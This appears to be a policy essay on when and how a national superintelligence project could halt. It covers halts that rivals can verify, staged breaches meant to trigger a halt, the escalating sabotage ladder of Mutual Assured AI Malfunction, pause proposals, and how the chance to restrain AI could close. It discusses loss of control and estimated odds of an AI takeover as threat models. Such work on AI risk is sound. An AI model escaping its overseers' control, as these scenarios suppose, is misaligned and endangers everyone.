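A halt that starts only after every rival agrees may never start. Anthropic earlier offered to slow down if its competitors did, which *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, called "a pledge that never has to be kept." A better rule would be to halt at once for as long as the project's lead safely allows, say three months, and extend the halt if the rivals show that they have stopped too. This would give the rivals a reason to respond, and the project would already be halted while it waited for them.

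If rivals are still going when the three months end, the government faces a hard choice about whether to restart. After a security breach, the project can restart once it has closed the route used in the breach. After a control failure, restarting to keep up makes sense only if the government still believes its own project is more likely than the rival's to keep its AI under control. It should have to put the evidence for that belief in writing.

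Rivals must also be able to verify the halt. The same blog post points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's recent six-week delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. If outsiders in the same country can't confirm a delay at a publicly traded company, Beijing is unlikely to believe Washington's claim that it has halted a secret project.

The political conditions for an agreement with China were poor in late 2026. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American hegemony, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Clayton also wants to stay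 ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, so an agreement with China alone might not satisfy him.

Clark answers that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons. Under the START treaties, they accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than algorithms. Amodei himself says any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk of secret cheating, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

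### How a rival could use the trigger

A rival that knows a project's halt conditions can try to trigger them. It might alter a training file clumsily enough to be detected, or let an American agent overhear a claim that it has stolen the weights. If each staged breach stopped the whole project for two weeks, four a year would halt it for eight weeks, or 15% of the time, with very little effort from the rival.

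The altered file would reveal a real weakness. Somebody who can make a clumsy change can probably make a careful one, so the project should respond as it would to any other tampering. The false rumour is harder to handle because it takes the rival almost no effort and requires no access. As with any tip that nobody can check, the project should inspect the site and extend the halt only if the inspectors find something. If the four staged breaches each led to a three-day halt, the project would lose 12 days a year, or about 3%.

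Keeping the exact thresholds secret would make them harder to exploit, but overseers would need to see them to enforce them. The government could announce that the triggers exist but show the thresholds only to the project's board and a committee of Congress. The public then couldn't judge whether the thresholds were strict enough.

A rival could also try to prolong a halt by appearing slow, if the project will restart only when the rival gets close. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold expects countries to spread disinformation that understates their progress. The project should therefore use cautious estimates of the rival's speed to set a maximum length for any halt that relies on its lead, rather than wait for proof that the rival has caught up.

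### Sabotage of a project that won't stop

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals will stop a national superintelligence project whether or not it has halt conditions. If the project loses control of its AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may dominate every other country. Either way, its rivals have a strong reason to disable it first, and they could escalate step by step:

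1. Spies get into the staff's messages and devices to learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy those sites.
5. The attacker strikes many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

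Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, and they hope the threat of attack alone would discourage countries from trying for a monopoly. To make the situation more stable, they want countries to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

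*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary halt is unlikely to work because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. It argues that a project modeled on the Manhattan Project would be no better, because satellites would spot it and China would not wait passively for it to finish.

If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, halt conditions could protect a project from attack. A rival that had seen the project stop when control looked too difficult would have less reason to hack it, although it would still fear a project that succeeded. Halt conditions would also make sabotage easier, because a small, visible act of tampering might stop the project without damaging a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues might prefer this to a missile strike.

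Covert sabotage by a foreign agency could also cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent, if the project didn't notice that its model was corrupted and kept using it.

Deterrence also depends on knowing how far a rival has got, and Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that countries could know this. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, as the American government's surprise at the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025. Progress may come in sudden jumps. The work is spread over many laboratories. The spying needed to track a rival's progress could provoke a crisis, especially because the same spies could steal the rival's methods.

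Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a nationwide cloud service, concluding that China is close to superintelligence, and attacking. If they missed a real breakthrough, they would do nothing until it was too late. Experts at RAND also thought the theory relied on optimistic assumptions, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). They noted that countries struggled to track one another's nuclear programmes, and that software would be harder to track.

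Katzke and Futerman disagree. They argue that intelligence agencies would notice a superintelligence project because it would need so much electricity, so many chips and so many well-known researchers. They are probably right about a very large new training run, but their argument is less convincing for automated research, which can run in existing data centres and would look much like ordinary use from outside. As AI does more of the research, spies may locate a project easily but find it very hard to tell how close it is to finishing.

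### Proposals that stop less

Several proposals would slow dangerous work without stopping everything. They differ in how much they would stop and in what would set them off.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) | Related research at every participating developer | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities |
| Barnett and colleagues (2025) | Dangerous training worldwide, and possibly the use of existing models | Governments agree that the risk is too high |
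| AI Futures Project (2026) | Work on more capable models at American companies | At the latest, around the time AI fully automates software engineering |
| Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) | The riskiest automated AI research | Automated research crosses a set danger threshold |
| Amodei (2026) | Use of a much stronger new model to build its successor | For 60 to 90 days after each such model |
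| A set distance from danger | Any advance that leaves too little time to react | A dangerous level comes within, say, two years' work |

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposes that when one developer's model fails a test, the others would be told and would pause similar work until they had suitable safeguards. It sets out four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, pauses arranged through a shared auditor, and a legal duty to pause. Competition law remains an obvious obstacle to developers agreeing to slow down together, and Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for safety work. The scheme would work badly between rival countries, because a government would have to tell its adversaries that a new model had a dangerous capability.

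The AI Futures Project offers American regulators four options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computers only to serve customers. The next would let companies resume some research but require them to reserve at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so any company that secretly used it to improve its models would also be giving the results to its competitors.

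Neither rule would work well for a secret national project, because it has no outside customers and publishing its research would help its rivals. A government could still fix the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable, and have an auditor check that the project keeps to it.

The group's third option, which it would use instead of fixed shares, limits automated research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's wait works the same way but is much shorter. How much time a project loses by waiting depends on how much the newest model would speed up research. Suppose a project trains two frontier models a year and waits 90 days before using each one for research, so it works without its best model for 180 days a year. If that model would have made research 20% faster, the project spends 180 days on work that would have taken 150, and loses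 a month a year. If the model would have tripled the speed, the project loses four months a year.

The rule therefore holds a project back only a little if automated research is disappointing and a lot if it is explosive, which is when a delay is most useful. That should make the rule acceptable to sceptics. But four months is the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate of America's lead, so if research is explosive, a project could not follow the rule for long unless its rivals did too.

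The last of the four options would cap the risk that each company may take, as estimated by outside assessors. For example, the AI Futures Project supposes a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and about 40% if American companies slow down while staying ahead of China. It translates the lower figure into a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, which gives a combined chance of disaster of about 42% over 18 months. The group admits that this is enormously high. The example shows that a country might gain little safety by slowing down if it insists on staying ahead.

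Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are more cautious about slowing down. Once automated research crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources towards making that research safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend preparations that would be useful anyway, such as better verification technology. They also say that no policy should put careful companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage, which a unilateral halt would do if it lasted longer than the project's lead.

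Keeping AI a set amount of time away from danger would work like the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Governments would estimate how long a well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, and stop progress while they still had time to catch anyone who cheated. They would have to stop earlier than they might expect, because each new model speeds up work on the next. If they want a year to react and the true time could be half their estimate, they need to aim for two years. They would also need to tighten the limit whenever better methods or more chips shortened that time.

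The idea measures how quickly somebody could break the agreement, which is what matters to a rival. But nobody can forecast AI progress accurately enough to estimate that. If the best models are already too close to superintelligence, governments would have to destroy them, but could not prove to one another that every copy was gone.

### How the chance to halt could disappear

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. His plan relies on the difference between training a model and running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, so inspectors can look for large data centres. Running it may take only a few chips, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would also have to look for very small sites.

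Deleting the model would not restore the situation before it existed, because a government might destroy every copy and still have no way to convince its rivals that it had. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training produces many copies on many chips.

Better methods also weaken limits on training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. Inspectors could find a site with 11,000 chips, but 28 would be easy to hide. A halt that lasted more than a few months would therefore need limits on research as well as on training.

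| How hard to reverse | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Methods become much more efficient, or somebody trains or releases a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Untracked chips spread, training works across many small sites, or society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | Countries refuse inspections, AI companies block restrictions, or nobody is willing to enforce the rules |

The political obstacles to a halt are mostly easier to reverse than the technical ones. Trump's refusal to work with Xi could end with one meeting or one election, but a training method can't be withdrawn once it is published. So even governments that think a halt is politically impossible today have good reason to protect the technical conditions for a later one. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor data centres, and sharing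 some information with rivals.

Barnett also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Critics could fairly object that this makes the argument hard to test, since someone can always claim that the window is about to close. But the recommended steps require a government to give up far less than a halt would, and most of them would also help a government that wanted to race, because it would also need to know where the chips are.

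A national superintelligence project could itself end the period in which a joint halt can be verified. It would develop more efficient methods, put chips in secret sites that foreign inspectors can't visit, and try to build a model whose deletion nobody can verify. If it wants its rivals to be able to join a halt, it has to stop before it trains that model. The checkpoint before pre-training is therefore the most important one for diplomacy as well as for control, and the project should tell its rivals that the checkpoint exists.
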